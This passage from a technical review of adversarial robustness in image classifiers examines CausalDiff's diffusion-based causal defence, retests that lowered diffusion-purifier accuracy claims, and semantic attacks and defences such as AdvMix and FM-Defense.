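If the new classifier recognised the true classes of clean images, the attack must have changed information that predicts the class. If it predicted targets well on unseen attacked images but was no better than chance on clean ones, the attack probably exploited something unrelated to class, which is the assumption behind DRRDN. The result may differ between attacks, so the test should include at least FGSM, PGD and CW. The results of Ilyas and colleagues make the first outcome more likely for PGD.

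## A diffusion model with class-causing and other factors

CausalDiff, like DRRDN, is based on the assumption that a classifier can resist an attack by moving the perturbation into the part of the code that doesn't determine the label. But it isn't trained on attacked images, and it generates images with a diffusion model, a much better generator than the VAEs in earlier defences. *CausalDiff* reports average accuracies under attack of 86.39% on CIFAR-10, 56.25% on CIFAR-100 and 82.62% on GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs. Several other diffusion-based defences had similar reported accuracies but lost most of their robustness when other researchers attacked them with better gradients.

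### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training mixes an image $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1 - a_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ rises, so that late steps contain almost nothing but noise. A network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ learns to predict the noise by minimising $\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - \epsilon\|^2$. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time, often over hundreds of steps. The prediction error also indicates how probable an image is. Averaged over steps and noise, it gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood, so an image whose noise the network predicts well is one the model considers likely.

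### The causal graph and the objective

In CausalDiff's graph, the class factor $c$ causes both the label $y$ and the image $x$, while the semantic factor $s$ causes only the image:

$$p(x, y, c, s) = p(c)\,p(s)\,p(x|c, s)\,p(y|c).$$

The paper writes $S$ for the class factor, $c$, and $Z$ for the other factor, $s$. In a photograph of a horse, $c$ should hold the features of the eyes, ears and mouth, and $s$ should hold the colour of the coat and the background. The graph is an assumption that training doesn't test, since training never changes one factor alone to check whether the label changes too. The independence of $c$ and $s$ also fails whenever class and background are correlated, as with the cows and camels.

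The objective starts from the information that the two factors share with the image and label together, which the paper expands as

$$I(x, y; c, s) = I(x; c, s) + I(y; c) - I(c; s) - I(x; y).$$

- $I(x; c, s)$ rewards factors that describe the image.
- $I(y; c)$ rewards a class factor that predicts the label.
- $-I(c; s)$ penalises any overlap between the factors.
- $I(x; y)$ depends only on the data, so training can ignore it.

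A bottleneck then limits how much detail the factors may store, which adds $-\lambda I(x; c, s)$. The same quantity now appears with both signs, and training approximates each in a different way. The resulting loss is

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c, s) - \epsilon\|^2 + \gamma L_{\mathrm{CE}}(c, y) + \eta\, I_{\mathrm{CLUB}}(c; s) + \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p(c, s|x) \,\|\, q(c, s)\right).$$

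The first term is the noise-prediction error when the network also receives both factors. The second is the cross-entropy of a classifier that receives only $c$, and the last is the KL divergence used in VAEs. $I_{\mathrm{CLUB}}$ estimates the dependence between the factors by training a network to predict $c$ from $s$ and comparing how well it does on true and shuffled pairs. Unlike MINE, it is meant to give an upper bound on the mutual information, which is safer to use as a penalty than a lower bound.

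The independence penalty doesn't really follow from the graph. If $c$ and $s$ are independent, as the graph assumes, the penalty term $I(c; s)$ is zero. If they are dependent but the rest of the graph holds, the correct expansion is $I(x; c, s) + I(y; c) - I(x; y)$, which doesn't contain $I(c; s)$. The term appears because the derivation treats the factors as independent in the numerator of a fraction and as dependent in the denominator. Penalising dependence may still be a good idea, but it's a design choice. The penalty's weight is $\eta = 0.00001$, compared with 1 for noise prediction and 0.01 for each of the other two terms. Larger values of $\eta$ made the diffusion model collapse.

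Training on CIFAR-10 uses only the noise-prediction term for 1,440 epochs, then the full loss for another 560. Training also hides both factors from the network in a tenth of the cases, so that the same network can be used as an ordinary diffusion model in the first step of inference.

### From suspicious image to label

CausalDiff labels an image in three stages:

1. *Purification.* It changes the image itself in five steps of gradient descent, each time lowering the noise-prediction error without using the factors. This moves the image towards something the diffusion model considers more likely.
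2. *Factor inference.* An encoder proposes starting values for $c$ and $s$. Ten further steps of gradient descent adjust them so that the network predicts the noise in the purified image better, averaging over ten noise levels at each step.
3. *Classification.* A classifier predicts the label from $c$ and ignores $s$.

The second stage is a form of analysis by synthesis, like the search in ABS, but it uses one generator for all classes, so the computation doesn't grow with the number of classes. *CausalDiff* is still slow, taking 4.97 seconds per image on an A6000 graphics card, compared with 2.22 for the purifier DiffPure and 0.011 for an ordinary classifier. Factor inference accounts for nearly all of this time, since purification followed by an ordinary classifier took only 0.29 seconds.

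The running time also affects how thoroughly anyone can test the defence. An attack that takes 100 steps and averages over 20 random runs at each step needs 2,000 passes through the system. Run one after another, these passes would take almost three hours per image, excluding the time to compute gradients.

### A test on artificial data

CausalDiff first tests the idea on 2,000 artificial points. Each point $x$ is a linear mixture of eight numbers drawn for $c$ and eight for $s$, and its label depends on whether a weighted sum of the entries of $c$ is above the median. The paper compares four models under a 100-step PGD attack with an L∞ budget: an ordinary classifier, a generative classifier that picks the label under which $x$ is most probable, a causal model with a single code for all factors, and a causal model with separate codes for $c$ and $s$.

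The ordinary classifier had the highest clean accuracy but fell to 0% at a budget of 1.2. At a budget of 6.4, the model with one code had 61.4% accuracy and the model with the code split in two had 71.8%. The average L∞ perturbation needed to change a correct label was 0.38 for the ordinary classifier, 5.30 with one code and 6.28 with the split code. Most of this gain thus came from inferring a code that explains the data, and about a sixth came from splitting the code.

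A budget of 6.4 may be too large, though. The reported results don't include the size of perturbation that would turn a point into a genuine member of the other class.

### Results on photographs

The CIFAR-10 tests used 512 randomly chosen test images. The attacks were AutoAttack, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 or an L2 budget of 0.5, and a 100-step version of StAdv, which shifts pixels, with a budget of 0.05. They were "unseen" because training used no attacks. The table includes the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC), which had the best average among the earlier methods, and partial versions of CausalDiff.

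| Defence | Clean | AutoAttack L∞ | AutoAttack L2 | StAdv | Mean under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 87.50% | 53.12% | 75.59% | 12.89% | 47.20% |
| RDC | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% | 82.38% |
| CausalDiff, encoder only | 91.99% | 0.00% | 0.00% | – | – |
| CausalDiff, purification only | 83.20% | 74.61% | 75.59% | 82.23% | 77.48% |
| CausalDiff, factor inference only | 91.21% | 69.14% | 84.96% | 91.21% | 81.77% |
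| CausalDiff | 90.23% | 83.01% | 86.33% | 89.84% | 86.39% |

On GTSRB, accuracy was 97.85% on clean images, 80.86% under AutoAttack with either norm and 86.13% in artificial fog. The average of 82.62% therefore includes a natural disturbance as well as attacks. (The paper's introduction gives 81.79%, but its own three scores average 82.62%.)

On CIFAR-100, CausalDiff had 56.25% accuracy under the L∞ attack, 3.1 points more than RDC, but its clean accuracy was 65.62%, compared with 80.47% for RDC. Its designers attribute this to too little training data and an older type of diffusion model. All the CIFAR-100 scores for CausalDiff and the other diffusion defences are multiples of 1/128, which suggests that the test used 128 images and that CausalDiff's lead over RDC under attack was four images.

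### What the split adds

With purification alone and no factors, accuracy under the L∞ attack was 74.61%, and factor inference raised this by 8.4 points. A change to the purifier had a much larger effect. An earlier method purified in the same way with the same kind of diffusion model, but drew its noise levels from the whole range and had 53.32% accuracy. Most of the 21-point difference comes from using only the 50 lowest levels, where the noise doesn't overwhelm the perturbation.

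The independence penalty has an even smaller effect. Without purification, setting $\eta$ to zero lowered accuracy under the L∞ attack from 69.14% to 65.04%, or by 21 images out of 512. Both versions kept two separate codes, so this comparison doesn't measure the whole contribution of the split. Comparing against a version with a single code, like the one in the artificial test, would measure it, but the CIFAR-10 experiments don't include such a version.

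The evidence that the factors are separate consists of two-dimensional plots of 5,000 correctly classified images, in which the class factors cluster by class and the semantic factors don't. A probe trained to predict the class from $s$ would be a much better test, because class information can be present without forming visible clusters.

The encoder alone has zero accuracy under AutoAttack, even though it learned the same factors with the same loss. Learning to separate the factors therefore gives no protection by itself, and any robustness must come from the search during inference.

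With that search, accuracy rises from 0% to 69.14%, which is hard to explain from the published settings. The search takes ten steps with a learning rate of 0.00001, starting from the encoder's codes. Unless the gradients are in the thousands, the codes barely move, and an image that fools the encoder should also fool the complete search. Perhaps the codes move much further than the settings suggest, or the learning rate is a misprint. Otherwise, the attack may have failed to obtain usable gradients through the search. Running the full system on the adversarial images that fooled the encoder would be a quick check.

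### Why diffusion defences are hard to attack

A typical diffusion purifier such as DiffPure adds noise to the input to mask the perturbation, then removes the noise step by step. This process causes two problems for anyone testing the purifier.

The first is computing the gradient. Exact gradients through dozens of denoising steps take a lot of memory, so many evaluations used approximations. BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) runs the real purifier but usually computes gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found this reasonable for simple filters and JPEG compression, which change images only slightly. Diffusion purifiers alter even clean images considerably, so BPDA gives poor gradients and the attack looks weaker than it should. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that purifiers with few diffusion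 steps were vulnerable because their gradients are easier to compute, while those with many steps lost accuracy on clean images.

The second is randomness. The standard remedy, *expectation over transformation* (EOT), averages the gradient over many random runs. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, argue that this is not enough. They found that the purifier's noise affected the output about 170 times as much as small changes to the input did. An attack that averages over the noise therefore targets an average purifier, while the test uses one set of random draws. The correlation between the averaged attack and the best attack for those draws was only 0.17.

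Liu and Wei removed the mismatch by using the same random draws for the attack and the test. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, accuracy under PGD fell from 71.9% to 23.7%, while averaging alone had reduced it only to 59.3%. A real attacker can't know the draws in advance, so 23.7% is too pessimistic an estimate of accuracy against a single submitted image. It measures how much protection the denoising gives without the help of unpredictable draws.

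Their measurements also contradict the usual explanation of purification, that it moves an attacked image back towards the clean one, because the average L2 distance to the clean image rose from 1.08 to 3.64. With the random draws fixed, however, the purifier shrank differences between nearby inputs to about a quarter of their size. A perturbation of 8/255 would then act roughly like one of 2/255, which helps but is often not enough. More noise shrinks perturbations further, and accuracy with fixed draws rose from 0.1% to 35.3% as noise increased over the range tested. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) concludes more harshly that such models rely on randomness and cannot remove perturbations. Liu and Wei's figures suggest that this is overstated.

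### How retesting lowered the claims

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) was among the first papers to show how much the choice of attack mattered. Lee and Kim computed gradients through a shortened denoising process instead of using a numerical approximation or BPDA. DiffPure's accuracy fell to 46.84%, and that of GDMP, a purifier that uses the input to guide denoising, fell to 24.06%. A full-gradient attack in *ADBM* (2024) reduced DiffPure's accuracy to almost the same level, 45.83%. Lee and Kim also found PGD with averaging considerably stronger than AutoAttack, which left DiffPure with 63.60% accuracy.

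*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found further mistakes in how earlier attacks computed gradients, including mismatched time steps and missing terms. It also changed how a test counts success, because testing a single purification is a poor measure of the risk. As with the deep Bayes classifier, an attacker can resubmit an image until the random draws produce a mistake. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) had made the same objection and proposed an attack that targets the most vulnerable random runs. *DiffBreak* found that a standard attack with correct gradients did about as well or better.

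The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. For entries marked as repeated runs, an error in any run counts as a successful attack.

| Retest | Defence | What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | DiffPure | Shortened process replaced numerical approximation | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| Lee and Kim | GDMP | Shortened process replaced BPDA | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| Liu and Wei | Standard diffusion purifier | Same random draws in attack and test | 71.9% | 23.7% |
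| Kassis and colleagues | DiffPure, ten runs | Corrected gradients | 36.9% | 17.2% |
| Kassis and colleagues | GDMP, ten runs | Corrected gradients | 31.1% | 7.0% |
| Kassis and colleagues | MimicDiffusion | Corrected gradients and 128 runs | 92.7% | 2.7% |

The last row exaggerates the effect of the gradients because it uses a very strict rule, under which any error in 128 runs counts. Even with a majority vote over the 128 runs, though, MimicDiffusion's accuracy was only 25.8%. Voting over ten runs raised DiffPure's accuracy from 17.2% to 39.5%.

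Kassis and colleagues then defeated the voting version too. Their low-frequency attack changes neighbouring pixels together, which noise hides less easily than changes to individual pixels. It limits the visible change to the image using a standard perceptual measure instead of a norm. Under this attack, DiffPure kept at most 3.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even with voting. Putting an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure didn't help, and accuracy was 0.8%. *TARO* (2026) repeated the attack on a version of DiffPure with a newer diffusion model and also measured 0.0%. It reports that its own purifier remains much more robust, though this is again a claim by a defence's own designers.

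### Where this leaves CausalDiff

Lee and Kim's study came out before CausalDiff, and Kassis and colleagues retested DiffPure, GDMP and MimicDiffusion but not CausalDiff. CausalDiff's figures therefore depend on its original evaluation, which relied on the kinds of attack that had made other diffusion defences look more robust than they were. The evaluation used AutoAttack, StAdv and BPDA with averaging over 20 runs, and CausalDiff kept 88.48% accuracy under BPDA. The same comparison lists GDMP at 76.22%, more than three times the accuracy that Lee and Kim found with better gradients.

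*CausalDiff* does say that the attacker computed gradients through purification, factor inference and classification. This is harder than it sounds because the first two stages are themselves gradient descent. A purification step without momentum has the form

$$x' = x - a \nabla L(x), \qquad \frac{\partial x'}{\partial x} = I - aH,$$

where $a$ is the step size, $I$ is here the identity matrix and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$. Standard software leaves out second derivatives unless the programmer asks for them. Without them, the gradient of the step is just $I$, and an attack that appears to use the full gradient has become BPDA. MimicDiffusion had this problem, since the input affects its output only through such gradients. The description of CausalDiff's attacks doesn't mention whether they included second derivatives.

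Some of the scores could also be explained by weak attacks. With factor inference alone, CausalDiff was 91.21% accurate both on clean images and under StAdv, so 100 steps of a white-box attack did not lower its accuracy. An attack with full access would normally be expected to find at least a few images close to a class boundary. StAdv is not weak in general, since DiffPure was only 12.89% accurate under it.

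None of this proves that CausalDiff fails. Its purifier takes only five steps, so computing exact gradients through it should be feasible. A convincing retest would include the second derivatives, average over many random runs, repeat the attack with fixed random draws, and increase the budget until accuracy reaches zero.

### Diffusion models as classifiers

A diffusion model can also classify images directly if its network accepts a class label. The classifier adds noise to the image, asks the network to predict the noise once for each class, and chooses the class with the smallest average error:

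$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y \; \mathbb{E}_{t, \epsilon}\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y) - \epsilon\right\|^2.$$

This replaces the ten VAEs of ABS with one network and needs no explicit semantic factor. RDC first purifies the image. On CIFAR-100, that step raised accuracy under the L∞ attack from 39.06% to 53.12%, so purification again provides much of the reported robustness.

CausalDiff's mean accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was four percentage points higher than RDC's, although RDC used a newer and generally stronger diffusion model. CausalDiff also avoids testing every class separately. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) write in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that the computation this requires makes diffusion classifiers impractical to evaluate fully on datasets such as ImageNet. Not every classifier of this general type is robust. In CausalDiff's comparison,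 SBGC had 95.04% accuracy on clean images and 0% under all three attacks.

### Comparison with adversarial training

RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust classifiers, tests models with AutoAttack and excludes defences that use randomness or optimisation when they classify an image. Huang and colleagues explain that adaptive attacks often break such defences, and that testing them properly takes more care and computation. CausalDiff uses both randomness and optimisation, so its score of 83.01% can't be ranked alongside those on RobustBench.

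The strongest classifiers under these rules rely on adversarial training, and the best of them also use diffusion models, but only to generate extra training images. Huang and colleagues add a second use. For each training image, a frozen diffusion model computes features from a noisy copy, and the classifier has to produce similar features from the attacked image. With $h_C(x')$ for the classifier's features, $h_D(x_t)$ for those of the diffusion model and $P$ for a small network that translates between them, the loss is

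$$L_{\mathrm{AT}} - \lambda\,\mathrm{sim}\left(P(h_C(x')),\, h_D(x_t)\right),$$

where $L_{\mathrm{AT}}$ is the adversarial training loss and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity. The diffusion model is no longer needed once training ends, so the method adds nothing to the time it takes to classify an image.

| Dataset and L∞ budget | Clean, without alignment | Clean, with alignment | AutoAttack, without alignment | AutoAttack, with alignment |
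|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.35% | 95.13% | 71.31% | 72.03% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 68.53% | 69.95% | 36.52% | 37.43% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 74.40% | 76.30% | 54.34% | 56.42% |

These are the best AutoAttack scores that Huang and colleagues obtained on each dataset. The gains are small, but clean and robust accuracy rose together, which is unusual for a robustness method. On CIFAR-100, an earlier adversarially trained classifier in CausalDiff's comparison scored higher, at 42.67%.

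A control experiment suggests that learning to generate images matters. When Huang and colleagues took the target features from a network trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 62.62%, compared with 64.09% using diffusion features and 63.35% with no alignment. But the diffusion features aren't robust enough by themselves, since a simple classifier trained on them, with the noise fixed, resisted only small perturbations.

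CausalDiff's 83.01% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 11 points higher than the aligned classifier's 72.03%. But DiffPure's reported accuracy fell by more than 20 points when Lee and Kim changed only how the attack computed gradients, and a similar drop would put CausalDiff below the aligned classifier. The 72.03% figure is more dependable for L∞ attacks because adversarially trained classifiers have ordinary gradients and return the same output every time. That figure doesn't extend to attacks such as StAdv, which defeated earlier classifiers trained on L∞ attacks almost completely.

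Huang and colleagues also say the aligned classifier's features are easier to "disentangle", but they mean that a few entries from a large dictionary of learned features can reconstruct them more accurately. Their method doesn't separate class from semantics.

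## Attacks that change semantic factors, and training against them

CausalDiff ignores the semantic factor when it chooses a label, but ordinary classifiers respond to both class and semantic factors. An attacker can therefore make an ordinary classifier mislabel an image by greatly changing its pose, colour or lighting while keeping its true class. Defences against small pixel perturbations don't cover these attacks, since new lighting may alter every pixel by more than the perturbation limit. A classifier can learn to ignore such changes, but if it ignores too much, it keeps the same label even when the true class changes.

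### Searching a generator's code

In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) created adversarial images without starting from an original image. They defined an *unrestricted adversarial example* as any realistic image that a classifier labels differently from a person. To find such images, they trained a generator $g(y, s)$ that produces an image from a label $y$, which is the class factor, and a random code $s$, which is the semantic factor.

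The attack keeps $y$ fixed and searches for a code that makes the victim model $f$ output a wrong label $t$. It minimises

$$-\log f(t \,|\, g(y,s)) + \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\left(|s_i - s_i^0| - \epsilon,\, 0\right) - \lambda_2 \log a(y \,|\, g(y,s)).$$

The first term rewards fooling the victim. The second keeps the $m$ entries of the code near a random starting point $s^0$, so that different starts give different images. The third requires a separate classifier $a$ to recognise the intended class, which helps only if $a$ makes different mistakes from the victim.

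Song and colleagues explain the attack's success with a linear approximation. If the victim's score is roughly $w \cdot s + b$, moving every entry of the code $s$ by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction changes the score by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Small changes to many entries add up, as small changes to many pixels do.

These images have no original to take a label from, so five workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site labelled each one, and the majority vote set its true label. Workers could also answer that an image belonged to no class. On ordinary MNIST digits, this procedure gave the correct label 99.6% of the time.

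The table compares the attack with pixel attacks under an L∞ budget. For the two certified classifiers, the middle column gives a proven upper limit on the success of any pixel attack within that budget. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, which the classifier sorted into men and women.

| Victim model | Pixel attack (budget) | Search over codes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first certified classifier | at most 35.0% (0.1) | 86.6% |
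| MNIST, second certified classifier | at most 5.8% (0.1) | 88.8% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 10.4% (0.3) | 85.2% |
| SVHN, adversarially trained | 59.9% (0.03) | 84.2% |
| CelebA, adversarially trained | 20.5% (0.03) | 91.1% |

These results don't contradict the certificates, which cover only small perturbations of existing images. The two columns also measure different things, because all the images generated for the certified classifiers fooled their target by design. The last column therefore gives the share of these images that workers assigned to the intended class, and omits any failed searches. Results were weakest for the digit 1, where workers labeled only 48.3% and 57.3% of the images made for the two certified classifiers as 1s. There are few ways to write a 1, so a large change to its shape may well turn it into something else.

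The attack transferred poorly to other classifiers. Five other MNIST classifiers labelled between 77.1% and 95.1% of the accepted images correctly. Adding noise of up to 0.3 per pixel lowered their accuracy to 63.0–84.9%, but this noise is an ordinary pixel perturbation, three times as large as the certified budget.

### Changing one factor at a time

*Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) changes a single semantic factor of existing images. Its VAE has an adversarial classifier that pushes class information out of the latent code and a penalty that makes its entries vary independently. On MNIST, the code has 20 entries, some of which control recognisable features such as thickness, rotation and width.

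The attack needs only the victim's labels. It adds random amounts to one entry of the image's code, over a gradually widening range, until at least 10% of the amounts tried change the label and the image is still similar enough to the original. It succeeded on more than 80% of images when limited to one particular entry, and on up to 100% when any entry was allowed. An attack on a code without separated factors never met the 10% requirement.

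The same change often worked on several images of a class. More than 70% of the changes computed from a single digit fooled the classifier on about 20% of other images of that digit.

However, nobody checked the labels of the altered images. Wang, Chen and colleagues relied on automatic similarity scores, which can't show whether a 7 is still a 7. They tried changes as large as 10 to codes that training had pulled towards a standard normal distribution, where values beyond 3 are rare. A 7 squeezed that far may have become a 1. On faces, the average structural similarity was only about 32 out of 100 for their best version, although the default threshold for a successful attack was 52. Reconstruction may also have changed some labels, since a VAE blurs images even when the code is unchanged.

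### Diffusion models as attack tools

Newer attacks replace these generators with diffusion models, which produce much better photographs. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) traces the approach from Song and colleagues' search to three diffusion attacks. DiffAttack (unrelated to the purifier study of the same name) converts an image into a diffusion model's latent code and alters that code or the model's attention. AdvDiff uses a classifier to steer the generation of a new image. NatADiff steers generation towards the overlap between the true class and a wrong one.

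Later versions differ in what they hold constant and what they need from the victim:

- *ScoreAdv* (2025) uses the gradient of the target model at every denoising step and blends the result with a noisy reference image.
- *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) trains for visual consistency and attack strength in separate stages, because earlier attacks often failed to preserve what the image showed.
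- *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) starts from a written description, so the image has to match the text instead of an original photograph.
- *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) directly optimises the latent code of a diffusion model's pretrained VAE. The decoder favours smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which are meant to transfer well to other classifiers.

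None of these attacks is clearly the strongest, because they assume different access to the victim model and have different goals. For example, *ScoreAdv* needs the victim's gradients, while *Latent Transfer Attack* is designed for victims the attacker can't inspect. When an attacker can only submit images and observe the answers, *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* argues that diffusion attacks can be less effective than attacks that use those answers directly. Without using the answers, an attack may push the image in a direction that doesn't cross the victim's decision boundary.

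### Keeping the label is easier than looking unaltered

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke et al., 2025) separates two requirements that many papers treat as one. People should still give the altered image its original label, and they should not rate it as noticeably more modified than a real image. In a study with 346 participants, three colour attacks and three diffusion attacks all failed the second requirement.

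Workers could also often tell the images of Song and colleagues from real ones. When shown a generated digit beside a real one, they picked out the generated digit 76.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They picked out images from pixel attacks with a similar success rate 92.9% of the time. Fazlija and colleagues criticise earlier human studies, including this one, for lacking statistical support. This criticism matters less for the labels workers gave the images, since they voted on 10,000 images for each certified classifier.

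The second requirement matters more in some uses than in others. Song and colleagues give the example of a stop sign made with an unusual font or size. Even if it looked odd, a driver would still read it as a stop sign, but it could endanger a self-driving car that misread it. An attacker who has to get an image past a human reviewer needs to meet both requirements.

### Finding the worst style

Training can target semantic changes in the same way that ordinary adversarial training targets pixels. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, call their method AdvMix. It keeps an image's class-related code $c$, replaces its style code $s$ with the one that most confuses the classifier, and trains on the result with the original label:

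$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\tilde{s}} L\left(f_\theta(g(c, \tilde{s})), y\right)\right].$$

The decoder $g$ is StyleGAN, a generator that receives a code at each resolution as it builds an image. In the version for faces, the code has 18 rows of 512 numbers. AdvMix treats the first eight rows as $c$. These control coarse features such as pose and may affect the label. The remaining ten rows are the style $s$. They apply at resolutions from 128 × 128 to 1024 × 1024 and mainly affect colour. For small coloured digits, only the final resolution, 32 × 32, counts as style.

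This split doesn't fully separate class from semantics. Pose stays in $c$ although it is irrelevant to whether someone is smiling, so AdvMix doesn't train against changes of pose. Gowal and colleagues accept this because the method only needs $s$ to be free of class information. They assume that it is, based on how StyleGAN works, and don't measure leakage with a probe.

Each training image first needs a code that reproduces it. An optimiser searches for one over 2,000 steps, comparing both pixels and the features of a pre-trained network. Many codes give nearly the same image, but not all of them mix well with other styles, so the search also requires the image to keep similar features when it receives a random style. AdvMix then looks for the worst style as follows:

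1. It draws a random style and combines it with the image's own $c$.
2. It takes seven gradient steps that raise the classifier's loss, without moving any entry of the style more than 0.03 from where it started.
3. It repeats this from five random styles and keeps the image with the highest loss.

A simpler method, RandMix, trains on one random style without searching. Comparing it with AdvMix doesn't fully isolate the benefit of the gradient steps, because AdvMix also uses the worst of five styles. Testing a version that uses the worst of five styles without gradient steps would separate these effects.

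### Results on digits and faces

Gowal and colleagues first coloured MNIST digits so that colour predicted the class in training but not in testing. Both style methods beat ordinary training, pixel-based adversarial training and *mixup*, which trains on weighted averages of two images. Swapping colours between digits breaks the false connection between colour and class.

The worst-case search mattered most when the generator rarely produced the styles the classifier needed in training. One test used a linear classifier on digits colored red, green or blue.

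| Digits used to train the generator | RandMix | AdvMix |
|---|---|---|
| Equal colours | 88.55% | 85.07% |
| 99% red | 83.18% | 85.02% |
| 99.9% red | 53.56% | 85.00% |

If the generator reproduces the last mixture, five random draws include a green or blue style for only about 0.5% of images. The gradient steps may therefore have helped find the missing colours, although 0.5% is already five times the rate RandMix would give. When the colours were equally common, RandMix did better, which Gowal and colleagues attribute to unstable adversarial training.

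On CelebA, they trained classifiers for smiling and three other attributes, which they did not name because they considered them sensitive. The attack in this table is the same search with ten random styles and 20 steps for each style.

| Training | Smiling, clean | Smiling, attacked | Fourth attribute, clean | Fourth attribute, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.22% | 18.60% | 78.05% | 0.23% |
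| Adversarial, L∞ 4/255 | 91.11% | 60.93% | 76.61% | 9.74% |
| RandMix | 90.36% | 23.51% | 76.41% | 0.42% |
| AdvMix | 92.29% | 74.55% | 79.47% | 47.95% |

AdvMix reduced the smile detector's error on clean images by about a fifth, from 9.78% to 7.71%. It also improved clean accuracy on the other three attributes, whereas pixel-based adversarial training lowered accuracy on those three.

The attacks on the smile detector seem to exploit a false connection, like the one between cows and grass. Brighter skin and rosy cheeks made the ordinary classifier more likely to classify a face as smiling. Gowal and colleagues suggest that such photographs look as though they were taken with a flash, when people are more likely to smile.

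Pixel-based adversarial training, which uses no generator, achieved about three quarters of AdvMix's gain for smiling under attack, but much less for the fourth attribute. AdvMix's scores under attack are upper limits, because the test uses the same kind of attack as the training, although with nearly six times as many gradient steps per image. An attacker could try thousands of styles instead of ten, or change the pose, which AdvMix does not change.

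People also did not check whether the altered faces kept their attributes. A new colour scheme can't easily remove a smile, but it could change hair colour or make-up. The other attributes are unnamed, so readers can't tell whether the score of 0.23% is due to a very fragile classifier or partly to images whose true label had changed.

### FM-Defense

Varying the semantic code can also test whether a suspicious image has been attacked. *Defending Adversarial Attacks via Semantic Feature Manipulation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proposes FM-Defense, which is based on the assumption that a clean 7 keeps its label when its strokes get thicker, while an attacked one does not. Because the attacker designed the perturbation for one image, it should stop working when that image changes.

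FM-Defense encodes the input with a VAE and decodes 100 variants for each selected entry of the code. For entry $i$, it computes

$$r_i = \frac{\text{number of variants that keep the input's predicted label}}{100},$$

and flags the input if any $r_i$ is below its threshold. It then reconstructs flagged images that are close to the thresholds and classifies them again.

The claimed detection rate of nearly 100% comes with many false alarms on MNIST. At a threshold of 85%, the detector caught 99.9% of CW attacks but passed only 13% of clean images. At the most balanced threshold, 30%, it caught 85–93% of attacks and passed 75% of clean images. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than one alarm in 250 would be real. On faces from CelebA, Wang, Chen and colleagues report that FM-Defense caught every attack with no false alarms, using only one randomly chosen part of the code.

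All these attacks were grey-box, and the attacker used only FGSM, DeepFool and CW. Wang, Chen and colleagues themselves caution that their results may owe something to weak attacks. An adaptive attacker could choose the perturbation $\delta$ to mislead the classifier on the variants as well:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} \; L(x + \delta, t) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\Delta}\left[L\left(g(E(x + \delta) + \Delta),\, t\right)\right].$$

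Here $E$ is the encoder, $g$ is the decoder, $\Delta$ is a random change to the code and $t$ is the attacker's label. Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest choosing at random from many autoencoders, but an attacker could average over similar autoencoders, as with other random defences.

The detector may not depend on semantic changes. Every variant passes through a VAE, which tends to blur away fine perturbations. If the classifier then predicts the true label instead of the one it gave the attacked input, $r_i$ falls even if the thickness hardly changes. Testing a reconstruction from the unchanged code would show how much varying the code adds.

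The same researchers' attack paper also undermines the assumption that clean labels are stable. On MNIST, they found a change to the semantic code that flipped the label of up to 100% of digits. The many clean digits that FM-Defense flags may also reflect this instability. An attacker could also submit an image from the semantic attack. Such images already lie close to what a VAE can generate, and FM-Defense's tests didn't include them.

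### The opposite error

Semantic attacks work because a classifier is too sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter. Jacobsen and colleagues studied the opposite problem, where a classifier responds too little to changes that do matter. They call $x^*$ an *invariance-based adversarial example* if a person labels it differently from $x$ but the network's output, or the output of one of its inner layers, is exactly the same for both.

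Jacobsen and colleagues produced examples of this problem by using their invertible network to generate pictures from one image's logits and another's remaining outputs. With a gradient-based search, they also found images of different classes with nearly the same logits in ResNet-152, an ordinary ImageNet classifier, so the problem is not specific to invertible networks.

An artificial test shows how such a fault can go unnoticed. The task was to decide whether a point in 100 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or radius 10. The invertible network reached 100% accuracy, yet Jacobsen and colleagues could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its prediction. A second classifier, trained only on the outputs that the first one did not use, didn't make this mistake. Those outputs contained class information that the logits lacked.

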